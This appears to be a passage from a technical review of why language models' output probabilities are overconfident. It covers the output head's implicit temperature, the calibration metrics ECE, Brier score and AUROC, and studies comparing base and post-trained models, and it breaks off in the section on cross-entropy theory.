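# Overconfidence in the final-layer probabilities of language models, and the role of the output head

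## From the last hidden state to a probability, and how calibration is measured

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution. Researchers also treat these probabilities as the model's confidence. If a model answers multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability of 0.9 to each letter it chooses, ideally those answers would be right nine times in ten. Many models are right less often, which makes them overconfident.

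Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case of overconfidence in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* They asked T5, a Google model, which process produces oxygen and sugar, and gave it four options. T5 assigned respiration a probability that rounds to 1.00 and photosynthesis, the right answer, one that rounds to 0.00.

Researchers disagree about the source of the overconfidence. Some attribute it to the training objective or to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, others to the last layers of the network. Another possible source is the output head, which applies a final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to turn the last hidden state into a score for each token. The head is worth examining even if it isn't the source, because it contains a factor that can make a model more or less confident without changing its answers.

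Developers publish little about their models' calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a full survey. Outsiders therefore have to do most of the measuring, and they need a model with public weights to measure anything that involves hidden states.

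### From hidden state to probability

One prompt in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) contains a multiple-choice question about what carries nitrogen straight from the air back into the Earth's crust. The options are lightning (A), cellular respiration (B), air pollution (C) and condensation (D). The prompt's instructions are to answer with only a letter, which the model predicts from the last token position of the prompt.

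At that position the network keeps a running vector of *d* numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, $h_0$, and each of the *L* layers adds two things to it: the output $a_\ell$ of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output $m_\ell$ of a small feed-forward network. The last hidden state is simply the sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

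Here the output head takes over. Its normalisation comes in two common versions. RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen models use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight:

$$n(h) = \gamma \odot \hat{h}, \qquad \hat{h} = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The vector of weights γ is the gain, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the version in the Pythia models, subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned offset at the end. In both versions, the division removes the length of the hidden state. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) points out that $\hat{h}$ always has length √*d*, so the prediction depends on the direction of the last hidden state but not on its length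 (up to the effect of ε).

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row $w_t$ for every token *t* in the vocabulary. The dot product of that row with the normalised vector is the token's logit, its raw score:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot n(h_L)$$

In GPT-2 Small this step turns 768 numbers into 50,257. Suppose, for illustration, that the logits for A, B and C come out as 3, 1 and 0, and that D and the rest of the vocabulary lie so far below that they can be ignored. The softmax converts logits into probabilities:

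$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The exponentials of 3, 1 and 0 are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 100 to every logit would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit margin, which is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, is 2 here, so A is about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as probable as B.

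Nothing in the formulas requires the vector to come from the last layer. Applying the same head to the hidden state after an earlier layer ℓ gives a layer readout, also known as the logit lens:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\, n(h_\ell)$$

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) applies the output head to each layer's hidden state to compute accuracy and calibration at that layer. These readouts need some care because training fits the head only to the last hidden state.

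### A temperature inside the head

Doubling the three logits, to 6, 2 and 0, changes the probabilities to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. Halving them, to 1.5, 0.5 and 0, gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A has the highest probability in every case. The common factor on all logits is the logit scale, and its reciprocal is called the temperature.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that multiplying the logits by a factor β has the same effect as raising every probability to the power β and renormalising. As β goes to zero, the distribution becomes uniform, and as β grows, all the probability moves to the most likely token. The paper also proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits leaves the top answer unchanged for every input. Confidence can therefore become badly wrong without any change in accuracy. In the example, a factor of 1.6 raises the probability of A from 0.84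 to 0.95. If A were the wrong letter, this would turn an ordinary mistake into a high-confidence error (a wrong answer with a probability of at least 0.95).

The factor has no fixed address. For a head with RMSNorm,

$$W_U(\beta\gamma \odot \hat{h}) = (\beta W_U)(\gamma \odot \hat{h}) = \beta z$$

so a larger gain and a larger unembedding matrix give identical logits. (With LayerNorm the learned offset has to grow along with the gain.) Analysts take advantage of this and fold the gain into the matrix before they study it, as Xu (2026) does in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes out the same step for both kinds of normalisation. A trained head thus contains a temperature, although no parameter bears that name. There is a complication in models that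 reuse the input embedding, transposed, as the unembedding matrix, an option that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes. There a larger matrix would also change what enters the network, but the gain can still carry the factor by itself.

In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) make the scale of the logits explicit. They hold the hidden state and each token's output vector at length 1, so every dot product lies between −1 and 1. If these dot products were used directly as logits, no token in a vocabulary of 50,000 could get a probability above about 0.00015, so the model needs a learned multiplier for each token. In a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the mean multiplier rose quickly at first and then roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. An ordinary transformer has no such parameter, but Loshchilov and Ginsburg note that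 the lengths of the rows of $W_U$ serve the same purpose.

A model that gets better at prediction should produce sharper distributions, and a rising scale is one way to get them, so the growth in scale does not by itself show growing overconfidence. The nGPT run is evidence that training keeps changing the scale for a long time, but it does not show whether training changes it too much.

The gain and the matrix are the same for every input, but the denominator of the normalisation depends on the hidden state, so earlier parts of the network can change the logit scale. If a component increases the hidden state's length along a direction that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero, the denominator grows and all the logits for that input shrink. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found final-layer neurons that work this way. So even if a bad logit scale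 explained overconfidence, the cause would not necessarily be the weights of the head.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns probability 0.8, 80% should be right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if more are right, it is underconfident. Calibration is defined over a collection of answers, so a single wrong answer at 0.84 doesn't show that the model is overconfident, since about one in six such answers should be wrong.

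The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the *N* answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.95, and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.75. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.55, and 22 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

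The absolute value in the formula hides whether a model is over- or underconfident. The signed gaps show this, as does a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence so that overconfident bins fall below the diagonal. The choice of bins can also matter a great deal. Suppose 34 of the 40 answers at 0.55 had been right instead of 22. The model would then be underconfident on those 40 and overconfident on the other 60, and its ECE would be 0.24. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.79, so the ECE would be zero.

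The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and only predicting the true frequencies minimises it on average. A poor score can come from bad calibration or from an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the score does not isolate calibration.

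AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that ability to separate right from wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it does not measure whether they match the actual accuracy, such as whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

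The 100 answers of the original example show how the measures come apart when only the confidences change:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 60 answers, 0.55 for 40 | 0.12 | 0.236 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 for the same 60, 0.55 for 40 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.61 |
| 0.67 for all 100 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |

Lowering the confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 corrects the calibration without changing the ranking. Giving every answer the overall accuracy, 0.67, also brings the ECE to zero and even yields a better Brier score than the overconfident model's, but the confidences then don't indicate which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE.

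A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model with a confidence of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but if 40% of its answers are wrong, its ECE is 0.38. The 14 chat models they tested show a milder version of this pattern. The more accurate models had clearly higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy had no detectable relation to calibration error (−0.21). Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the contrast suggests that a model's probabilities can become better at separating right answers from wrong ones while remaining poorly calibrated.

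With two answer options, changing the logit scale alters ECE but never AUROC. With more than two, it can also alter AUROC, because it preserves the order of the tokens within each question but not always the order of the answers across questions. For example, suppose the leading option on one question is 2 logits ahead of one other option, with the rest having negligible probability, and the leading option on a second question is 3 logits ahead of three equal options. The leading options have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.87. Doubling the logits changes these to 0.982 and 0.993, which reverses their order.

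### What "confidence" refers to

All of these measures take as given a confidence and a judgment of right or wrong. Papers use three different quantities as the confidence, and results for one may not hold for another.

The probability of a token or option comes directly from the output head. Some of the probability may go to tokens that are not option letters, such as the "The" that begins a full sentence, so researchers must choose whether to rescale the option probabilities. Jiang and colleagues divide each option's probability by the total for all options. If the four letters have a total probability of 0.5 and A has 0.42, A's rescaled probability is 0.84.

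The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, so many studies use the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.9. The product also depends on wording. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the correct answer "devoted" has a probability of 0.04 and the paraphrase "dedicated" has 0.94. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) instead measures confidence in an answer's meaning. It samples many answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and uses the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence.

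Finally, a model can state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". The digits are tokens with their own probabilities, but the number they spell may not match the probability the model assigns to the answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this stated confidence as a separate channel. Ordinary users see only this one of the three quantities.

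*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much measured confidence depends on the context in which an answer is scored. The study took answers from five open post-trained models on four question sets and computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities in different contexts, keeping the answer fixed. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. Models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the full prompt. Part of the low figure probably reflects format, since a model that sees only a question may put much of its probability on openings other than the bare answer. AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757 with the full prompt, so the context changed how the answers ranked as well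 as the size of their scores. The weights of the output head were the same throughout. A finding of overconfidence therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and scoring method.

### Next-token probability and truth

A next-token probability is a forecast of how the text continues, not of whether a claim is true. In one of Xu's examples, "She poured the milk into the" could continue with "cup" or "glass". A model that splits its probability evenly between the two is not wrong or uncertain about any fact. A token can therefore have a low probability because there are several good continuations. A token can also have a high probability when the claim is false. Once a model has written the first half of a wrong name, the second half may get a probability near 1 because the spelling is certain. A model that predicts text well also gives a high probability to a misconception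 that most writers repeat.

Four-option questions remove most of these problems, which is why so much of the research uses them. The whole answer is one letter, exactly one letter is correct, and no other wording competes with it. They still require the assumption that, in the text the model imitates, the letter after such a question is usually the right one. If so, a good forecast of the letter is also a good estimate of the probability of being correct. However, results on letters are weak evidence about free-form answers.

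Treating token probabilities as forecasts suits base models better than post-trained ones. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so its probabilities are forecasts of that token. In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards for good answers. When they use rewards, a token's probability reflects how well answers containing it scored during training, and it need not match how often the token would appear in text. Post-training can also change any weight in the network, including those of the head, so a difference in calibration between a base model and its post-trained version does not by itself show which part of the network caused it.

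## Released models compared before and after post-training

Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google publish many of their models both before and after post-training, so anyone can measure how it changes calibration. Studies usually find that the post-trained version is more overconfident. They disagree about the size of the change, which stage of post-training causes it, and how much comes from the prompt instead of the weights.

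### The first comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used several multiple-choice collections, including BIG-Bench, which is large and varied, and MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects. The largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, which is difficult, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

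The base models' calibration also depended on the question format. The prompt had to list the options with letters, and the model had to answer with a letter. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

The same paper reports a short experiment on versions of these models that Anthropic had post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Their calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. The confidences behaved roughly as if RLHF had multiplied the logits by 2.5. In the earlier example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, that factor would raise the probability of A from 0.84 to 0.99. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort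 calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that was also trained on next-token prediction and then with RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that such post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. OpenAI withheld the training method and data, so outsiders cannot trace the worse calibration to any particular step.

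### Five pairs on factual questions

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which covers subjects of widely varying fame, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Each model wrote its most likely token at every step, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the correct name or an alias. Two annotators checked 500 high-confidence errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong, so faulty marking does not explain the results.

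The table gives the main results, base model first. The third column follows from the paper's counts.

| Model | High-confidence errors | Share of high-confidence answers that are wrong | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52.3% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55.3% → 45.6% |
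| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51.0% → 43.4% |

After post-training, high-confidence errors were 10.0 to 35.4 times as common. These multiples reflect both the number of high-confidence answers and the share of them that were wrong. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the number of answers given a confidence of at least 0.95 rose about fourfold, from 1,444 to 5,592, and the share of those that were wrong also rose about fourfold. For Qwen3-8B, that share rose nearly tenfold. The share is the better measure of lost calibration, because a model can be confident more often and still be well calibrated if its answers are right.

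Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The base models usually gave low probabilities to their guesses about these subjects.

The paper is a preprint, and its tables are inconsistent. The LLaMA-3.1-8B base model has 38 high-confidence errors in the main results, 23 in the breakdown by question set and 63 in a comparison of training stages. For Qwen3-8B, the increase in high-confidence errors after post-training is 35.4 times in one table and 10.0 times in another. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main results but rises in the breakdown, where LLaMA-3.1-8B goes from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. The main results and the breakdown cannot describe the same run, because the main results give the LLaMA base model an accuracy of 55.3%, which is higher than its accuracy on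 either question set.

How to interpret the ECE depends on whether accuracy rose or fell. If LLaMA-3.1-8B did lose about 10 points of accuracy, that loss could explain as much as 40% of the rise in its calibration error, and higher confidence would explain only the rest.

Measuring confidence by the geometric mean of token probabilities also causes problems. A three-token answer with a geometric mean of 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.86, so the model would often not repeat some of the answers counted as "high-confidence". Longer answers can also contain many easily predicted function words, which raise the average, or several interchangeable words, which lower it, even if the model's knowledge is the same.

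These problems don't change the direction of the effect, since each fully post-trained model in every table makes more high-confidence errors than its base model. The size of the increase is much less certain. The conflicting figures for Qwen3-8B suggest the estimates could be off by a factor of three or more.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether repeated sampling exposes the errors. They drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, and the same wrong name recurred for 68.4% of the high-confidence errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in post-trained ones.

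Losing the ranking itself would be worse than an excessive logit scale, but part of the apparent loss probably comes from measuring uncertainty with only ten samples. A sharpened distribution often produces ten identical answers, and identical answers don't show which questions are harder. The probabilities still contained some of that information. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, half of them right and half wrong, confidence separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

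### The chat template and the weights

A post-trained model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, while a base model receives plain text. Most before-and-after comparisons therefore change both the weights and the prompt.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. They tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, running each post-trained model both in the base model's plain format and in its own chat template. In the chat template, they started the assistant's turn with "Answer:" so that the next token would be a letter rather than a polite opening.

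| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template | Error rate, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

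On average, ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the plain prompt and to 0.220 with the template. About five sixths of the full increase therefore came with the new weights alone. Post-training raised accuracy in all six models, by 3.7 points on average with the plain prompt, so falling accuracy cannot explain the rise in ECE.

The template accounts for roughly half of the increase in the two Llama models and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B, a difference between families that the average doesn't show.

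The last column helps interpret the others, because a model that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Both Gemma models have an ECE nearly equal to their error rate. The larger one has the lower ECE because it makes fewer mistakes, and there is little sign that it is less certain. The Llama models have an ECE of about half their error rate at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In these pairs, greater size mainly reduced the number of errors and did less to match confidence to accuracy.

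This reading assumes the reported ECE covers only the model's chosen answer. The paper describes calculating ECE over all four options, but its values do not fit that description. Gemma 3 4B, for example, was right 58% of the time. Even if it had been certain of every choice, its ECE over all four options would be only 0.21, half the reported figure.

Huang and colleagues ran a template test of their own on three pairs, counting high-confidence errors:

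| Model | Base, with solved examples | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper concludes that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but its counts give this limited support. Dropping the template removed 49% of the additional errors in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The introduction gives the remaining increase as 4.1 to 6.0 times the base count, but omits Mistral-7B's figure of 13.7 times.

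The design also has a flaw. The bare prompt, as printed, differs from the base model's prompt, although the text describes them as identical. The base model received two solved examples and an instruction to answer with only a name, while the post-trained model received just the question and "A:". The prompt therefore changed in a second way when the template was removed. Kim and Kang found that a bare question greatly lowered the measured probability of an answer, which suggests that this second change could have a large effect.

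Even without the flaw, the two studies need not conflict. The number of errors above 0.95 can change a lot when confidences shift slightly near that threshold. If the template raises many confidences from 0.93 to 0.96, it can add many errors to the count but at most 0.03 to the average confidence. The template could therefore easily affect the count more than the ECE.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the weights because they used the same plain prompt before and after post-training. They also asked the models explicitly for their confidence in three ways. For P(True), they showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct and took the probability of "true" as its confidence. The other two methods asked for a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". In all 18 combinations of model and method, the post-trained version was worse calibrated than the base version,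 with or without the template.

The template itself had mixed effects on P(True), lowering the ECE in three of the six models. Base models were also poorly calibrated when they stated percentages, with ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52, so the good calibration of their token probabilities does not carry over to the numbers they write.

### Answers presented as the model's own

In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models to judge how likely an answer was to be correct. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message.

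Models assigned higher confidence to answers in the assistant's turn. On MMLU, the average difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for verbal phrases. Calibration error rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. The difference in confidence varied widely between models. With P(True), it was 0.31 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.07 for Qwen3 30B.

The "own" answer in this experiment was often not one that the model would have given, because the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, including the three wrong ones. The confidences for the four options should total 100%, since exactly one is correct. The average totals were between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message, so moving the answer to the user's message reduced the excess but didn't remove it.

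The effect also appeared on an open-ended version of MMLU, where the average difference in confidence was between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the method. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it as well, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22 on the multiple-choice version. GPT-5.2 has no public base version, so this result does not show what its post-training did.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model trusts its own generation process. Another possible explanation is the post-training data. If the assistant's turns in that data mostly contain good answers, an answer's appearance in an assistant turn is evidence that it is correct, and a model that has learned this will give such an answer more probability. The wording may also contribute, because at least in the prompts that ask for a percentage, the question is about "your answer" in one condition and "the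 answer" in the other.

### Which stage of post-training

Post-training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that an automatic checker accepts, such as the correct result of a mathematics problem.

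Companies rarely publish the model after each stage of post-training. Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training of LLaMA-3.1-8B, is an exception, and Huang and colleagues measured all four of its checkpoints on their 22,267 questions. The first-token columns give the entropy and the logit margin at the start of the answer. Entropy is lower when the distribution is more concentrated.

| Checkpoint | High-confidence errors | Share of high-confidence answers that are wrong | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
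|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Every post-training stage made the distribution sharper and added high-confidence errors. SFT caused the largest relative increase in these errors, about fourfold, and DPO added the largest number of them. Answers stayed at about three tokens, so their length cannot explain the trend.

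The paper's second sequence, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, is harder to interpret. High-confidence errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is mostly due to style, because the SFT model answered in sentences of around ten tokens, and ordinary choices among words like "The" and "is" pulled the geometric mean below the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

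Huang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by looking at the first token. Its entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and then to 0.70 after DPO. They describe the sharpening as steady, although the first-token margin fell slightly after SFT, from 1.59 to 1.47, before rising to 3.85 after DPO. More importantly, the final model's answers averaged 29 to 41 tokens. The first token of such an answer is often just the start of a sentence, so a high probability there doesn't show confidence in a fact. The first token is a much better measure for the Tülu models, whose answers are short.

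Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of three models of nearly the same lineage: Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. They measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, so its length and phrasing matter less. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were both better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the same distinction based on the training objectives, grouping SFT with pre-training and DPO with reinforcement learning.

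The Tülu figures do not fit such a sharp division, and neither does a comparison in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025). The paper compares Pythia base models with the Dolly models, which start from the same Pythia weights and are trained further on instruction data. The task was to decide whether a sentence from a medical abstract states a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

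Instruction training made these models more confident but not more accurate. None of them did much better than guessing, which gives 25%. Pythia 7B was right 25.1% of the time and Dolly 7B 24.0%. Yet ECE rose from 0.131 in Pythia 7B to 0.363 in Dolly 7B, and from 0.149 to 0.564 in the 12B pair. The entropy over the four options, which has a maximum of 1.39, fell from 1.32 to 0.91 in the smaller pair and was 0.53 in the larger Dolly model.

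Because the models lack skill at the task, this result shows clearly that confidence can rise without accuracy, but it is narrow evidence. Pythia's low ECE doesn't show that it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, since assigning nearly equal probabilities to four options also gives a low ECE. The study's most confident model is named "qwen-7b-base" but listed as instruction-tuned. Most of its predictions had a confidence above 0.95, at an accuracy of 32.8%. If the name is correct, it is an overconfident base model.

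The evidence that DPO increases overconfidence is more consistent than the evidence that SFT does. The SFT mixtures differed in size, with 940,000 examples for Tülu 3 and about 200,000 for Zephyr, and the studies also measured confidence differently. Either difference could explain why one study found a clear effect of SFT and another did not.

RLVR matters because developers use verifiable rewards to train models for long reasoning. In the Tülu sequence, it raised the number of high-confidence errors by 37% compared with DPO. This result comes from a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model answering short factual questions, so it is weak evidence about large models that reason at length before they answer.

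### What a before-and-after comparison can locate

Comparisons of models with public weights before and after post-training give strong evidence that post-training raises confidence beyond what accuracy justifies. The effect appears across several developers, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and for both multiple-choice letters and short free-form answers. These comparisons do not show where in the network the change occurs.

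The logit margin would increase if the output head applied a larger scaling factor, or if earlier layers produced a final hidden state that pointed more strongly towards one token. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to examine the weights and hidden states, or swap parts between the models from before and after post-training.

In the prompt experiments, changing the template, or moving an answer from the user's message to the assistant's turn, alters confidence without changing any weights. This narrows the possible explanations a little, because a constant factor in the head cannot produce such differences on its own.

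*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a similar idea in its theory. To allow for uneven effects of post-training, it assumes that the scale of the relation between the final logit margin and correctness can vary by question. The paper assumes this to make its analysis possible and does not measure the variation.

However, a larger scaling factor in the head would amplify any differences in the hidden state, including differences between prompts. The prompt experiments therefore show that the hidden state contributes to the overconfidence, but they don't show whether the head also contributes.

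## Theory of next-token training: when it calibrates and when it sharpens

Base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice letters and short answers, but there are two opposing theoretical arguments about whether next-token training should produce this calibration. In the first, training should make models ever more confident, because the loss keeps falling as the logits of correct answers grow. In the second, training should calibrate them, because the same loss is lowest when probabilities match true frequencies. Both arguments are mathematically correct, and which one describes a given model depends largely on whether training uses new text or repeats the same examples.

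### One loss, two arguments

For each token of the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

$$\ell = -\log p(y)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, or log loss. Suppose a context continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of *p* and B a probability of 1 − *p*, its average loss is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). The table compares this with the loss when A is the only continuation in the training data.

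| Probability given to A | Average loss, A follows 70% of the time | Loss, only A ever follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

When A follows 70% of the time and B follows the rest, the average loss is lowest if the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.7. Moving from 0.7 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.35 each time A follows but raises it by 3.4 each time B follows. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule, or proper loss, when the true probability gives the lowest average value. The squared error behind the Brier score is another example.

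When only A occurs, there is no lowest point. The loss keeps falling towards zero as *p* approaches 1.

Among a thousand different training documents that contain this context, about 700 continue with A and about 300 with B. If the model instead trains on one document a thousand times, the continuation is always the same and nothing stops *p* from rising, even though a new document has a 30% chance of continuing with B.

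Long contexts rarely occur twice in a corpus, so the model sees most of them with only one continuation. This alone doesn't cause overconfidence in a single pass over the data, because the model predicts each document before learning from it. If it tends to give 0.99 to continuations like A and 0.01 to those like B, it incurs a loss of 4.6 nats whenever a new document continues with B. The training loss is therefore a fair estimate of the loss on new text. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) treats the two losses as equal in its theory and cites the single-pass training of many large language models as a case where this is reasonable. With repeated passes over a small fine-tuning set, the training loss can fall below the loss on new text, because the model can partly recall the continuations it has already seen.

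### How correct answers push the logits up

In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain why training can sharpen a model's probabilities. They split the logit vector into its norm (length) and direction, and prove that multiplying the vector by any *s* > 1, which raises the logit scale, never lowers the probability of the top class. When the top class is correct, lengthening the vector therefore reduces the loss without changing the prediction.

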